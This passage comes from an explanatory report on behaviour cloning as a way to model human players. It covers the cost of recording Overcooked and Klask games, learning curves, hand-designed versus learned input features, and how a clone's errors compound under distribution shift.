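Knott and colleagues could reuse the software when they designed four new kitchens, but they needed new recordings. They again collected and filtered games from Mechanical Turk, keeping 28, 31, 28 and 31 for the four kitchens, or about six hours of play if these games were as long as the earlier ones. They also considered training a separate clone for each player, but couldn't get enough play from any one person.

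Researchers still rely on the 2019 recordings. Zhang and colleagues used them in 2026 to build their human proxies, with 70% for training and 30% for the proxies used in the final test. In Forced Coordination, that 30% was three recordings, so the final-test proxy for that kitchen learned from about nine minutes of play. Zhang and colleagues also tested their agents in 100 new kitchens, but paired them only with other agents. A cloned proxy for each of those kitchens would have needed new recordings, and making 16 per kitchen would take 80 hours of paired play.

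The complaint that data collection takes too long is therefore weak for one kitchen but much stronger for a hundred. The reuse of old recordings is ambiguous evidence that collection takes too long, since researchers also like to test on the same data as everyone else.

### What players charge

Zhang and colleagues recruited their 73 players through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They paid each player $11, which averaged $19.46 an hour. The median session lasted 34 minutes but included only six games of 200 timesteps each, which is three minutes of play if the game ran at its usual speed. The rest of the session went on a tutorial, questionnaires and other preliminaries. A study that only needed recordings could collect more play in the same time.

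If every recorded game cost two payments of $11, sixteen recordings would cost $352. If a third of the games were unusable, the researchers would need 24 and pay $528, before the website's fees. Players' pay for a single kitchen would be less than the cost of a few days of a programmer's time. A hundred kitchens would cost $52,800, although having each pair play several kitchens in one session would reduce this a lot.

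Physical equipment adds to the cost of collecting data. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) recorded people playing Klask, a table-top game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. The parts for their robotic table cost under $2,500. A lab tournament produced 27 minutes of play, which they say is about as much as one session on a physical robot can yield.

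The Klask table takes 50 readings a second, so those 27 minutes contain 80,591 timesteps. The data from the five Overcooked kitchens contain about 91,000 timesteps, from more than eight times as much play. Each Klask timestep gives a model much less new information than an Overcooked one, because the ball has hardly moved since the previous reading. Timestep counts are therefore a poor way to compare datasets, and the numbers of games and people are more useful.

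Sohm and colleagues also had to work out each player's actions from changes in the peg's position, because the system had logged the positions but not the actions. The description of the state already included the peg's velocity, so a clone could have predicted these inferred actions almost perfectly without learning anything about Klask. The researchers therefore set the velocities to zero in training.

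Mirroring every game across the board also quadrupled the data without anyone playing more games. This is sound for teaching a robot to play, because the board is symmetrical, but riskier for modelling people. A right-handed player may well favour one side, and mirroring would hide that preference.

### The learning curve

Whether another hour of recording is worth paying for depends on how quickly a model's error falls as the data grow. A common way to describe this is a power law:

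L(N) = E + A × N^(−α)

L(N) is the model's cross-entropy on new people after training on N recordings. E is the error that would remain with unlimited data. It includes people's inconsistency, relevant information missing from the inputs, and any pattern the network is too small to represent, so it can be higher than the noise ceiling. The second term is the avoidable error. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.

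To halve the avoidable error, we need k times as much data, where (kN)^(−α) is half of N^(−α). N cancels, which leaves:

k = 2^(1/α)

If α is 0.35, k is about 7.2. With α at 0.5 it would be 4, and with α at 0.2 it would be 32. Suppose that E is 0.69, and that a clone trained on 16 three-minute recordings has an avoidable error of 0.40. With α at 0.35, the curve continues like this:

| Recordings | Paired play | Avoidable error | Cross-entropy |
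|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 minutes | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| 116 | 6 hours | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 840 | 42 hours | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 6,087 | 304 hours | 0.05 | 0.74 |

In this invented example, the first halving of the error takes an extra five hours of play and the third takes over 260. Under any power law, each halving takes more data than the last, so a rough model trained on little data is a better choice than a precise one trained on much more, unless the last few hundredths of error matter.

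Sohm and colleagues measured a curve for Klask, using a computer player to supply more games than people could. They trained clones on between 80,000 and 5 million timesteps, five times at each size, and tested how much of the variation in the player's actions the clones could explain:

| Timesteps | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| 80,000 | 44% |
| 250,000 | 57% |
| 1 million | 62% |
| 5 million | 67% |

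Tripling the data at the start improved prediction by 13 percentage points, and the next twentyfold increase improved it by 10, so 5 million timesteps may still be too few for prediction. But when the clones played whole games, those trained on 80,000 timesteps did as well as those trained on 5 million. At every dataset size, their goal difference was about 0.015 per game worse than that of the player they copied.

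The network had only two layers of 64 units, and a larger one might have kept improving. The computer player also had one consistent style. Real players differ from one another, so a curve for them would probably take longer to flatten.

### Thirteen thousand gambles

Choices between gambles are one of the few areas where researchers have collected enough human data that psychological theories no longer predict better than neural networks. In a small 2015 competition to predict such choices, an ordinary neural network did far worse than the psychological theory BEAST. Bourgin and colleagues argued that the network had too little data, because people's choices are so noisy that a standard network needs a massive sample to learn from them.

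*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that a later contest provided 210 pairs of gambles for training, and that fairly generic machine-learning models beat psychological theories in it. The ordinary network that Bourgin and colleagues tested was still typically 20 percentage points off after about 100 problems. The amount of data needed to beat theory depends a lot on which flexible model is learning, so 210 is not a general threshold.

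In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) drew on about 13,000 problems that Bourgin and colleagues had introduced, in what they call the largest experiment on risky choice to date. They had networks search for the best version of each theory and then gradually relaxed its assumptions, rather than only testing whether a network could outperform the theories.

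*Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* reports that even the best versions of classic theories such as prospect theory left a large part of people's choices unexplained. The model that did better mixes earlier theories differently depending on the gamble, including its largest and smallest payoffs and how much the payoffs vary. A researcher with only about 100 problems could hardly have found this, because each kind of gamble would have come up only a few times.

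The number of people per problem also matters. The collection has about 19 judgements for each problem. If these were independent choices, and people were evenly split on a problem, the measured share choosing one gamble would typically be off by about 12 percentage points by chance. With the full training set, the networks that Bourgin and colleagues tested were typically off by just under 10 points. Much of that remaining error may therefore be noise in the measured shares, which would shrink with more people per problem but not with more problems.

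A model trained on a large online sample can also learn noise specific to that sample. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* compared these online choices with laboratory choices from the 2015 competition. The online choices contained extra, patterned noise, which the most successful network had learned. This helps the network predict online workers, since the noise is part of how they choose, but makes it a worse model of people in general. Training on another 13,000 problems from the same source would only fit the network more closely to that source.

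### Recordings made for other reasons

The cheapest data are records that someone already keeps, such as Lichess's records of chess games. For most video games, the nearest equivalent is the footage that players post online. This footage is plentiful, but behaviour cloning also needs the player's actions, and *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) points out that footage rarely shows which keys the player pressed.

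One solution is to infer the missing actions. Researchers record a smaller set of games with the key presses and use it to train an inverse dynamics model, which estimates each action from its effect on the screen. They then use the model to label the online footage. *Pixels to Play* (2025) describes an earlier Minecraft model that got most of its training data this way.

Inverse dynamics models still need recorded play to train on. The large ones that Pillai and colleagues review used about 1,000 to 2,000 hours, which would cost between $19,000 and $39,000 at the rate Zhang and colleagues paid. The labels are also least reliable for rare actions, where a model of human behaviour most needs them. Researchers often report only overall accuracy, which can be high even when a model misses most of these actions. When Pillai and colleagues applied their own method to the game *Cyberpunk 2077*,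 it worked much better for some parts of the game than for others. A clone trained on such labels would copy the labelling mistakes as if people had made them.

Posted footage probably also over-represents people who are good at a game or entertaining to watch. A researcher who pays players can choose whom to recruit, including beginners.

Consent is simpler with paid players too. The university ethics board approved Zhang and colleagues' study, and the participants had signed up for research. People who post a game for others to enjoy have usually not been asked whether a program may learn their habits. Consent matters most for models of individuals, because a model that predicts one person well could also reveal things about them that they never meant to share.

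### Getting more from each demonstration

*UBCL* (2025) criticises imitation for depending heavily on large sets of demonstrations, and proposes generating varied players by reinforcement learning instead. But *Pixels to Play* notes that reinforcement learning requires someone to modify each game so that the program can read a reward, which usually limits the approach to one game at a time.

Other researchers still use imitation but try to reduce the number of recordings it needs. Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, study a method that chooses each action in two steps. A state predictor predicts where the player is likely to be a moment later, and an inverse dynamics model picks the action that leads there.

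The advantage comes from situations where people do different things. Suppose that players at a junction steer left (−1) half the time and right (+1) half the time. A clone that has to output a single number, and pays the square of its error, does best by outputting 0. It drives straight ahead, as nobody did, and its average error is 1. If it also knew the player's next position, it could get the steering exactly right, and its error would be 0. Schäfer and colleagues prove that this gain is never negative, and that on average it equals:

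Δ = average over s of [the variance, over possible next states s′, of the expected action given s and s′]

At a junction where everyone turns left, Δ is zero and knowing the next state adds nothing. The state predictor also makes mistakes, which can send the player the wrong way. Roughly, if the two models are otherwise equally good, the method needs no more demonstrations than cloning as long as the squared error from these mistakes stays below Δ.

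The first tests used four simple mazes in which a player had to reach a series of goals. One person recorded 50 demonstrations for each maze. To get within 10% of the best achievable score, behaviour cloning needed four times as many demonstrations as a predictive inverse dynamics model in three mazes and twice as many in the fourth. The largest ratio at any score threshold was five. Microsoft, where most of the researchers work, uses this best case in *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models*, which advertises the method as needing "as few as one-fifth the demonstrations".

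The harder test was a 36-second route through a level of *Bleeding Edge*, a 3D video game, with 11 points to pass. The new method passed 87% of them after 15 demonstrations, and cloning passed 81% after 25, so Schäfer and colleagues report that cloning needs 66% more demonstrations. But they only tried 5, 15, 20, 25 and 30. If both methods improve steadily with more data, the new method could have reached 80% with 6 to 15 demonstrations, and cloning with 21 to 25. Cloning could therefore need between 1.4 and 4.2 times as many demonstrations as the new method.

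The ten demonstrations saved amount to six minutes of play. The saving would matter more where each demonstration takes an hour or occupies a robot. The method can also learn its state predictor from footage without key presses, which might help with the labelling problem, but these experiments didn't use such footage.

These results don't show that the method predicts people better, because the tests measured whether the program reached its goals. In the 3D game, the state predictor picked one recorded run at random and looked up where that player had been at the same point in time, so the program was largely following one person's route and correcting for deviations. That is a sensible way to finish a course, but a model of human behaviour has to give the probability of each route. At the junction, an ordinary clone that outputs probabilities can already learn that left and right are equally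 likely. Predicting the next position first only moves the uncertainty from the action to the position. Schäfer and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to models that output probabilities, because others have found gains with such models in robotics, but those gains were also in completing tasks.

This method also needs more demonstrations when human behaviour is varied. In one of the mazes, it needed five times as many human recordings as demonstrations from a planning program that always took the best step. People's detours and pauses, which are part of what a human model is supposed to learn, made the next state harder to predict.

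### Measuring how much is enough

Researchers could find out how many recordings they need for a kitchen by measuring its learning curve. They could record 64 pairs of players, set aside 16 pairs for testing, and train clones on 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 of the rest, repeating each size with several random selections. They would then fit E, A and α to the results. At three minutes a game, the recordings would take just over three hours of paired play. At $11 a person, they would cost about $1,400 in pay, not counting discarded games.

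The test pairs must not appear in the training recordings, even in other games. Otherwise the curve partly measures how well the clone reproduces people it was trained on, and it will underestimate the data needed for a new player. The curve also estimates three numbers from only five points, so it is safer for judging the effect of the next doubling than for predicting results with a thousand recordings.

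A cross-entropy curve isn't enough on its own, because the Klask clones kept getting better at prediction long after their play had stopped improving. Gao and colleagues recommend running the whole task as well as checking the error on held-out recordings, because demonstrations contain mistakes and mix several people's styles. For a clone meant to train an AI partner, the most relevant curve is the partner's score with real people, which may flatten earlier or later than the curves for the clone's predictions and its own play.

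With α at 0.35, each doubling of the data removes about 22% of the avoidable error. In the invented example, going from 16 recordings to 32 would lower the cross-entropy by 0.09 and take 48 more minutes of play, while going from 840 to 1,680 would lower it by 0.02 and take 42 more hours. Measuring the curve again in a second kitchen would show whether α and E from the first can be reused. If they can, a team could set the budget for its next kitchen before recruiting anyone.

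## Hand-designed features: what they save and what they prevent

How quickly a clone learns from recordings also depends on how researchers describe each situation to it. If every arrangement of cooks, onions and pots counts as a separate situation, very few will occur twice in an hour of play. A good description groups situations in which people behave alike, so one recorded choice can teach the model about many of them.

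*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) puts a number on this for a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state. With |S| possible states, games of H timesteps and N recorded games, behaviour cloning can keep the reward it loses, compared with the demonstrator, to about:

|S| × H² / N

If hand-designed features merge states until a tenth as many remain, the same guarantee requires a tenth as many recordings, provided the demonstrator acts the same way in all the states merged into one.

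This formula applies to a model that learns about each state separately. For models that share what they learn between states, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives a similar result that depends mainly on the model's dimension, which is roughly the number of weights it can adjust. A simple model with one weight for each pair of an input and an action would have about 14 times as many weights with 910 inputs as with 64, so it would need about 14 times as much data for the same guarantee. Neural networks often do much better than such guarantees, so the real difference could be far smaller.

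### Sixty-four numbers

Carroll and colleagues chose their features because they had so little human data. They published the list and the total of 64. The split below is one that fits, with two numbers for each position and four for each set of directions:

| What the numbers describe | How many |
|---|---|
| For each cook, the relative positions of the nearest onion, dish, soup, onion dispenser, dish dispenser and serving area | 24 |
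| For each cook, the relative positions of the nearest pots that are empty, hold one onion, hold two onions, are cooking or are ready | 20 |
| The direction each cook is facing | 8 |
| Which squares next to each cook are empty counters | 8 |
| The partner's position relative to the cook whose action the model predicts | 2 |
| That cook's own position in the kitchen | 2 |

A model needs less data when its input includes relative positions, because each one describes many arrangements. On a floor five squares wide and three deep, two cooks can stand in 15 × 14, or 210, different arrangements, but there are only 44 possible positions of one cook relative to the other. In 12 of the arrangements, the partner stands immediately to the right. If the model's only input is the relative position, a recording of someone waiting for their partner to move in one of these 12 also trains it for the other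 11. The real list of features also includes the cook's absolute position, so the network has to learn when to ignore that position.

The AI cooks in the same study received a complete description of the game as 20 grids, each the size of the kitchen. They could practise in simulation for as long as the researchers wanted, so they had less need of hand-designed features. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also used a list of 64 hand-designed features, again because there were few recordings of people playing together.

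### The full grid

Yang and colleagues instead gave their clones the complete description. It has 26 layers, each a grid of seven by five squares, which makes 910 numbers, compared with the 66 they count in the hand-made version. According to a programming guide to the game, *Overcooked*, some layers mark where each cook stands and faces, others mark the counters, pots and dispensers, and others record the contents of each pot and how long the soup still has to cook.

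The researchers say they had to use the full grid because it would be very hard to write one list of features that worked across all their kitchens. They blame their plain clone's failure to deliver any soup partly on the full grid and partly on the number of kitchens. They can't separate the two causes because they didn't train a clone on hand-made features in the same kitchens.

Yang and colleagues' other results suggest that the number of kitchens mattered a lot. Clones given the same full grid, but trained on games from the test kitchen, predicted much better with half as many recorded timesteps. The researchers suspect that these single-kitchen clones did well by memorising.

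Their network also gets some of the benefit of relative positions from its first layers, which are convolutional. These layers apply the same small filters at every square, so a pattern learned in one corner is recognisable in another. The later layers still have to learn which pot is nearest and how to reach it, information that the hand-made list partly supplies.

### When two situations look the same

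Features save data by discarding information, but people's choices sometimes depend on that information. The published list of 64 features includes whether a pot is cooking but not how long it has left. Suppose a player with empty hands stands between the onions on the left and the dishes on the right. When the soup has 18 timesteps left, 90% of players go left to start another soup and 10% go right. When it has three left, the split reverses, and 90% go right to fetch a dish.

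If everything else is equal, these two situations produce the same 64 numbers. When both are equally common, a model does best by giving each direction a probability of 0.5, which results in a cross-entropy of 0.693. A model that could distinguish the two situations would reach 0.325. More recordings would only bring the clone's predicted probability of going left closer to 0.5. A clone with memory could count the timesteps since the soup began to cook, but Carroll and colleagues' clone received only the current state.

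Moving to a new kitchen can cause the same problem. Suppose a wall stands two squares to a cook's right, with the pot beyond it. In the first kitchen the gap in the wall is at the top, so 90% of players go up and the rest go down. In the second the gap is at the bottom, and the percentages are reversed. The list describes only the counters right next to each cook, so it can be identical in the two situations. A clone trained in the first kitchen would then have a cross-entropy of 2.08 in the second, worse than the 1.79 from guessing uniformly among the six actions. The full grid shows where the gap is, but a clone trained in only one kitchen may not learn to use that information, because the gap never moves.

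*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the trade-off for artificial agents. A coarser description leaves fewer states to learn and may make behaviour easier to transfer, but it can also make the best policy impossible to express. Using many features doesn't always make a description detailed. In one of the paper's examples, 5,460 features distinguished only 370 situations.

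Researchers who design artificial agents can judge a description of a situation by how much reward an agent loses by using it. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) proves that agents can treat nearly identical situations as the same and lose only a limited amount of reward. This guarantee is less useful for models of human behaviour, because people respond to things that don't affect the reward. For example, an agent would lose nothing by treating a kitchen and its mirror image as the same, but doing so in a model of people would hide any preference for one side. Mirroring the Klask games could hide such a preference too.

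Good predictions don't prove that the description is complete. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026), simulated people chose repeatedly between options and learned from the rewards they received. Networks given only the past choices, not the rewards, predicted the next choice better than chance and better than four simple methods, including one based on how often people repeat their last choice. A researcher with only these scores might not notice that the rewards, the main cause of the choices, were missing.

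### Lists written for a few kitchens

The project's later code, which the *Overcooked* guide reproduces, uses a longer list that adds tomatoes, walls and the remaining cooking time. In the guide's example, the list has 96 numbers. It has room for only the two pots nearest each cook, so in a kitchen with three pots, like the one Yu and colleagues designed, the third would be missing from that cook's part of the list. A programmer can make room for more pots, but this lengthens the list, so an existing network would no longer fit it.

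Strouse and colleagues wrote a different list of features because they thought learning from images would need a lot of human data. Their list included the name of the kitchen, which they used to choose between five sub-networks, one for each layout, so their clone had no sub-network for a sixth kitchen. CoGrid, a toolkit for building games of this kind, has a similar limit. One of its features identifies which of seven layouts is in use, another describes up to three customer orders, and its grids cover at most 7 by 11 squares. To include anything else, such as a player's health, someone has to write a function that calculates it.

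Still, the work of writing features grows more with the variety of environments than with their number. Knott and colleagues followed Carroll and colleagues' cloning procedure, so they could keep the existing kind of input for their four new kitchen layouts. Researchers need a new list of features when the game gains new objects or rules, or when something that hardly mattered before, such as the position of a distant wall, starts to affect what people do.

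### Letting the network find the description

A simple driving model might receive a few chosen variables, such as the driver's speed and the distance to the car in front. More flexible models receive the lane lines on a map and the recent paths of nearby road users, and a network learns which of these matter and how to combine them, so nobody has to define a "safe gap" in advance. People still decide how much of the map to include and how many seconds of movement to record, and a driver may react to something missing from both, such as a pedestrian's glance.

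Yang and colleagues' network learned its features for describing a kitchen through self-play. Their clone kept those features in frozen early layers and still learned to imitate the simulated human, so features learned by cooking well were also useful for predicting a slower cook. But self-play needs a simulator and a known reward.

Other researchers start from networks trained on large collections of images, video or text. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, tested two such networks, CLIP and R3M, as the input to simulated robots trained by imitation. The robots did well in their training environments but much worse when the researchers changed details such as the table texture or camera position.

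Their real robot also used pre-trained networks for images and language, and learned from over 115,000 human demonstrations. It picked up the right object in 91.7% of trials under familiar conditions, but only 45.8% when the camera pointed in a new direction. All its training data came from one camera angle. A hand-designed list of object positions would have stayed the same when the camera moved, if a separate system could measure those positions reliably. These tests measured whether robots completed tasks, not whether they predicted human behaviour.

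Pre-trained descriptions may also need adjusting before they match how people see things. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) used a wide range of tasks to train an extra step that transforms image descriptions from four pre-trained networks. In experiments where people learned categories or rewards from pictures, the transformed descriptions explained their choices better than the originals for all four networks, though the evidence was a little weaker for one.

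Language can describe a player's style, but it leaves out much of what a clone needs to predict each move. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) matches stretches of Overcooked play to sentences. In an example from Cramped Room, the same sentence was the closest match at timesteps 100, 200, 300 and 400. It described the player as quickly putting onions in the pot and preferring speed to precision. That description might help a model distinguish a hasty player from a careful one, but it doesn't include where the player is standing.

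### Hand-made and learned inputs compared

*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) provides the clearest recent comparison. It tested models of how people choose between lotteries described in words. A method that extracted features based on psychological theory did particularly badly, while machine-learning models that used no theory did well. When the descriptions were numerical, BEAST-GB, which combines machine learning with the theory BEAST, kept its advantage. According to the paper, features based on other theories might do better on text.

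This fits the kitchen results, since psychologists had designed their theories around payoffs and probabilities. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) still calls BEAST the leading predictive model for the problems in the 2015 and 2018 prediction competitions. Hand-made features can therefore remain competitive for years when the problem format stays fixed.

Learned models can also help researchers find features they have missed. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a method in which researchers compare how well a theory and a flexible network predict each choice. Where the network predicts much better, the theory is probably missing something. In one application, researchers trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of a four-in-a-row game, far more data than most projects have. The comparison exposed systematic failures in an existing theory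 of how people plan.

Hand-designed features are also useful for checking a model that doesn't use them as input. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compares the distribution of each feature in human data with its distribution in simulated behaviour, including highway driving. It uses hand-designed features because they have a physical meaning. If a simulated driver keeps the wrong distance from other cars, a researcher can see what has gone wrong, whereas a difference in one of a network's internal numbers may be impossible to interpret.

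### Goals need features too

People who favour imitation can reply that goal-based models also depend on hand-designed features, because someone has to decide what the person being modelled might want. For example, if the reward in a model of commuters includes only travel time, the model can't explain why some commuters avoid motorways.

Yu and colleagues still had to do much of this work to define their hidden rewards. For their kitchen with several kinds of order, they listed 11 events, including picking up a tomato, delivering a soup and putting an ingredient in a pot where it would do serious harm. Each event had two or three possible weights, which makes 23,328 combinations. None of the events involves the partner's position, so no combination directly rewards a cook for staying out of the way.

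A list of goals can be shorter than a list of features for imitation because the simulator already contains the environment's rules, such as walls and cooking times, so the reward doesn't have to include them. Practice in a simulator also takes little effort to generate, so the agent can use the full grid as its input. These savings are lost without a good simulator.

### A test of whether pre-training is enough

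To find out whether pre-training has removed the need for hand-made features, researchers could train four clones on the same recordings:

- one that starts from random weights and receives the hand-made list
- one that starts from random weights and receives the full grid
- one that starts from a pre-trained network and receives the full grid
- one that starts from the same pre-trained network and receives both the grid and the list

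*HOC2R* (2026) predicts where people's hands touch objects, using frozen image descriptions. Its experiment has a useful design, in which the test tasks stay fixed while the training set grows from 5 tasks to 20, and each larger set contains the smaller ones. Training on more tasks improved predictions on tasks from the same source, raising one accuracy score from 40% to 56%, but the version trained on five tasks did best on an outside dataset. This could be chance, because there was only one training run for each size. A similar test with models of human behaviour would need several runs per size.

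The clones should predict new people in both familiar and new kitchens, and at least one kitchen should contain something the list leaves out, such as a third pot. If the pre-trained clone with only the grid did as well as the clone with the hand-made list, even with very few recordings, and adding the list did not improve it, the features would no longer be needed in that game. If the list still helped, the pre-trained network would be missing something that the list's designers had known to include.

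Researchers should also report what each approach cost, including the hours spent writing features and the computing used for pre-training.

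## Why learned models fail in situations outside their data

Even a clone with well-chosen inputs and plenty of recordings can predict badly in situations that the recordings don't cover. Researchers call the difference between the situations in training and those in use distribution shift. In an Overcooked kitchen it can come about in four ways:

- The clone makes a small mistake, such as leaving an onion on the wrong counter, and has to carry on from a situation that no recorded player was ever in.
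- An AI partner plays in a way that people don't, so it and the human reach situations that two people never produced together.
- The clone has learned to rely on a cue that merely accompanies an action, and the link between the two breaks in use.
- The people or the rules change, as they did when Overcooked players had to begin starting the soup themselves.

Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, collecting more games between two people won't show how people react to an AI that blocks the corridor.

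The clone's own mistakes also matter more when it plays a whole game or predicts several seconds ahead, because it then has to work from situations that its earlier choices produced. A model that predicts only a real player's next action always starts from a situation the player reached, so its earlier errors don't affect its later predictions. The Maia chess models were scored this way.

### How a model's own errors add up

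Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from these errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task has T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and that the person always takes the same action in a given state. Let ε be the clone's average error rate in the situations that the person reaches. The bound then follows in four steps:

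1. Until its first error, the clone is in exactly the situations the person would be in, so ε describes how often it goes wrong.
2. The chance of at least one error during the task is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε.
3. After an error, the worst that can happen is a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which is at most T.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T.

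If J stands for the expected total cost, this gives:

J(clone) ≤ J(person) + T²ε

If a clone with a 1% error rate can never recover, every step after its first error is also wrong, so step t is wrong with probability 1 − 0.99^t. Adding this up over 100 steps gives about 37 wrong steps on average, whereas a clone that recovered immediately would average one.

| Steps (T) | Wrong steps with immediate recovery | Wrong steps with no recovery | T²ε |
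|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 400 | 4 | 303 | 1,600 |

If the clone cannot recover from mistakes, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 20 almost quadruples the number of wrong steps. In a typical Overcooked game of 400 timesteps, the upper bound on wrong steps exceeds 400 and is therefore uninformative, but the clone still gets three quarters of the steps wrong.

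Most tasks allow some recovery from mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for the number of mistakes a clone makes when it predicts a sequence from its own previous output. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the result is about 29 mistakes. In a kitchen game, a cook who walks the wrong way can turn round at the next timestep, but two clones that block each other may stay stuck until the game ends, so Carroll and colleagues made stuck clones act at random.

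### Asking people about the clone's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects on-policy data, meaning data recorded while the trained system itself is acting:

1. Record a person doing the task and train a clone.
2. Let the clone act, and save the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the person what they would have done in each of these situations, and add the answers to the data.
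4. Train a new clone on all the data so far, and go back to step 2.

In the early rounds, the person can also take control sometimes, because a poor clone wastes effort in situations that a better one would never reach. After enough rounds, the expected extra penalty over a task of T steps is at most about uTε. The error rate ε is the one that remains in the situations the clones reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the person takes over straight afterwards. If u is 5 and the error rate is 1%, the extra penalty on a 100-step task is about 5 instead of up to 100. If a single wrong action can ruin the whole task, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears.

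DAgger outperformed earlier methods in two video games, a kart race and *Super Mario Bros*. A person supplied the correct actions for the kart race, but a planning program supplied them for Mario, so collecting more of them took no human time.

Paying people to label the data soon becomes expensive. A three-minute game of Overcooked has about 1,200 timesteps. If someone takes three seconds to say what they would do in each situation, one game takes an hour to label, and five rounds of ten games take 50 hours. At the $19.46 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid their players, the labels for one kitchen would cost about $970.

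The answers may also be wrong for a model of human behaviour, because a player in a live game has about 0.15 seconds per timestep. Someone with three seconds to think may avoid the mistakes people make when they hurry.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a more natural version, in which people periodically play with the latest AI partner and the researchers retrain the human model on those games. The players act at full speed and nobody has to label anything. These games cover situations created by the AI partner but not those created by the human model's own errors, because a real person is playing in its place. Researchers could fill this gap by starting some games from positions where the human model had got stuck and letting a person take over.

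On-policy data are even harder to collect outside video games. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot's real-world attempts use up time, equipment and human supervision, and that a failure may damage something. Testing a half-trained driving model on a public road to find its errors would be dangerous.

### When the bound is too pessimistic

The T²ε bound describes the worst case, and later theory shows that behaviour cloning can avoid it under some conditions. The original argument multiplies by T twice, once for the chance of an error somewhere in the task and once for the damage it does. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, avoid one of these multiplications. They show that when a clone minimises cross-entropy, the number of recordings directly limits the chance that it will differ from the person at any point in the whole task. For N recordings, their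 guarantee is:

reward lost ≤ 8 × R × log(2|Π| / δ) / N

R is the maximum total reward for one attempt, |Π| is the number of policies the clone could have learned, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If the maximum reward per step is 1, R equals T, so doubling the length of the task doubles the possible loss instead of quadrupling it.

This guarantee requires the clone to use the same network at every step, as almost all practical clones do. If it learned a separate policy for each timestep, log |Π| would grow with T, and the quadratic growth would return.

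The other conditions are harder to meet when the demonstrator is human. The clone must be able to represent the person's policy exactly, which a clone without memory can't do if the person is following a plan that isn't visible in the current state. The guarantee also assumes that the person always does the same thing in the same state. For demonstrators who vary, Foster and colleagues prove that the loss may shrink only in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it can take four times as many recordings rather than twice as many. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows with T² again, and on-policy data don't help unless the policies satisfy further assumptions.

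In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the clones' losses did not grow with the length of the task. They did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complicated policy. The demonstrators in the walking and Atari experiments were neural networks, and each clone had the same design as the network it copied, so it could represent the demonstrator's policy. Researchers cannot match a clone's design to the demonstrator's in this way when the demonstrator is a person.

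Foster and colleagues also describe cases where on-policy data help a lot. In one, the demonstrator's first move is very complicated, but correcting a wrong first move is easy. A learner that can ask for help after its own mistakes can learn the correction instead of the first move. This works well for training a robot, but it doesn't work for a model of human behaviour, which has to predict the person's first move.

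### Demonstrations that never run out

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested whether clones still fail when they have as many demonstrations as they can use. They wrote programs that move a simulated robot arm roughly as a person would, varying the grip, speed and route, and occasionally making a mistake and recovering. Their system can generate up to 200,000 timesteps a second, so in several experiments the clones trained on a constant stream of new demonstrations and could not run short of data or memorise it.

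In both tasks Park and Levine tried, a clone that chose a new action at every timestep failed almost completely. Clones that chose 25 actions at a time, and carried them all out before observing the state again, did far better. One possible reason is that a clone that decides more often has more chances to make a mistake. Another is that the demonstrator follows a plan, which a clone can't detect from the current state alone. When Park and Levine had the demonstrator make a new plan at every timestep, the gap narrowed but did not close, so both reasons may apply.

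Giving the clone recent states as input, to address the problem of the hidden plan, helped it predict the demonstrator's actions but could make it worse at the task itself. Park and Levine suggest that the clone may have learned to repeat its previous action, or that the extra inputs created more ways for a situation to be unfamiliar, but they have no firm explanation.

Park and Levine also changed the scale of some inputs without adding or removing any information. The clones' prediction errors on the demonstrations were almost identical, but their success at the tasks differed a lot. Their prediction errors also differed in the situations that the clones themselves had reached.

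These results are good evidence that more recordings of the same kind won't necessarily stop a clone from drifting into situations its data doesn't cover. More data might still help if it covered the situations that clones reach by mistake, which none of these streams was designed to do. Larger networks also continued to improve, up to about half a billion parameters. The demonstrators were still programs, and the tests measured how well a robot finished a task rather than how well a model predicted a person.

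### Cues that merely accompany an action

A model trained by imitation can also fail because it has learned the wrong reason for what people do. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls this causal misidentification. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) gives an example from driving. A network may learn to predict braking only once a car's brake light is on, because that is easier than learning which situations make drivers brake. The more information a network receives, the more of these cues it can learn.

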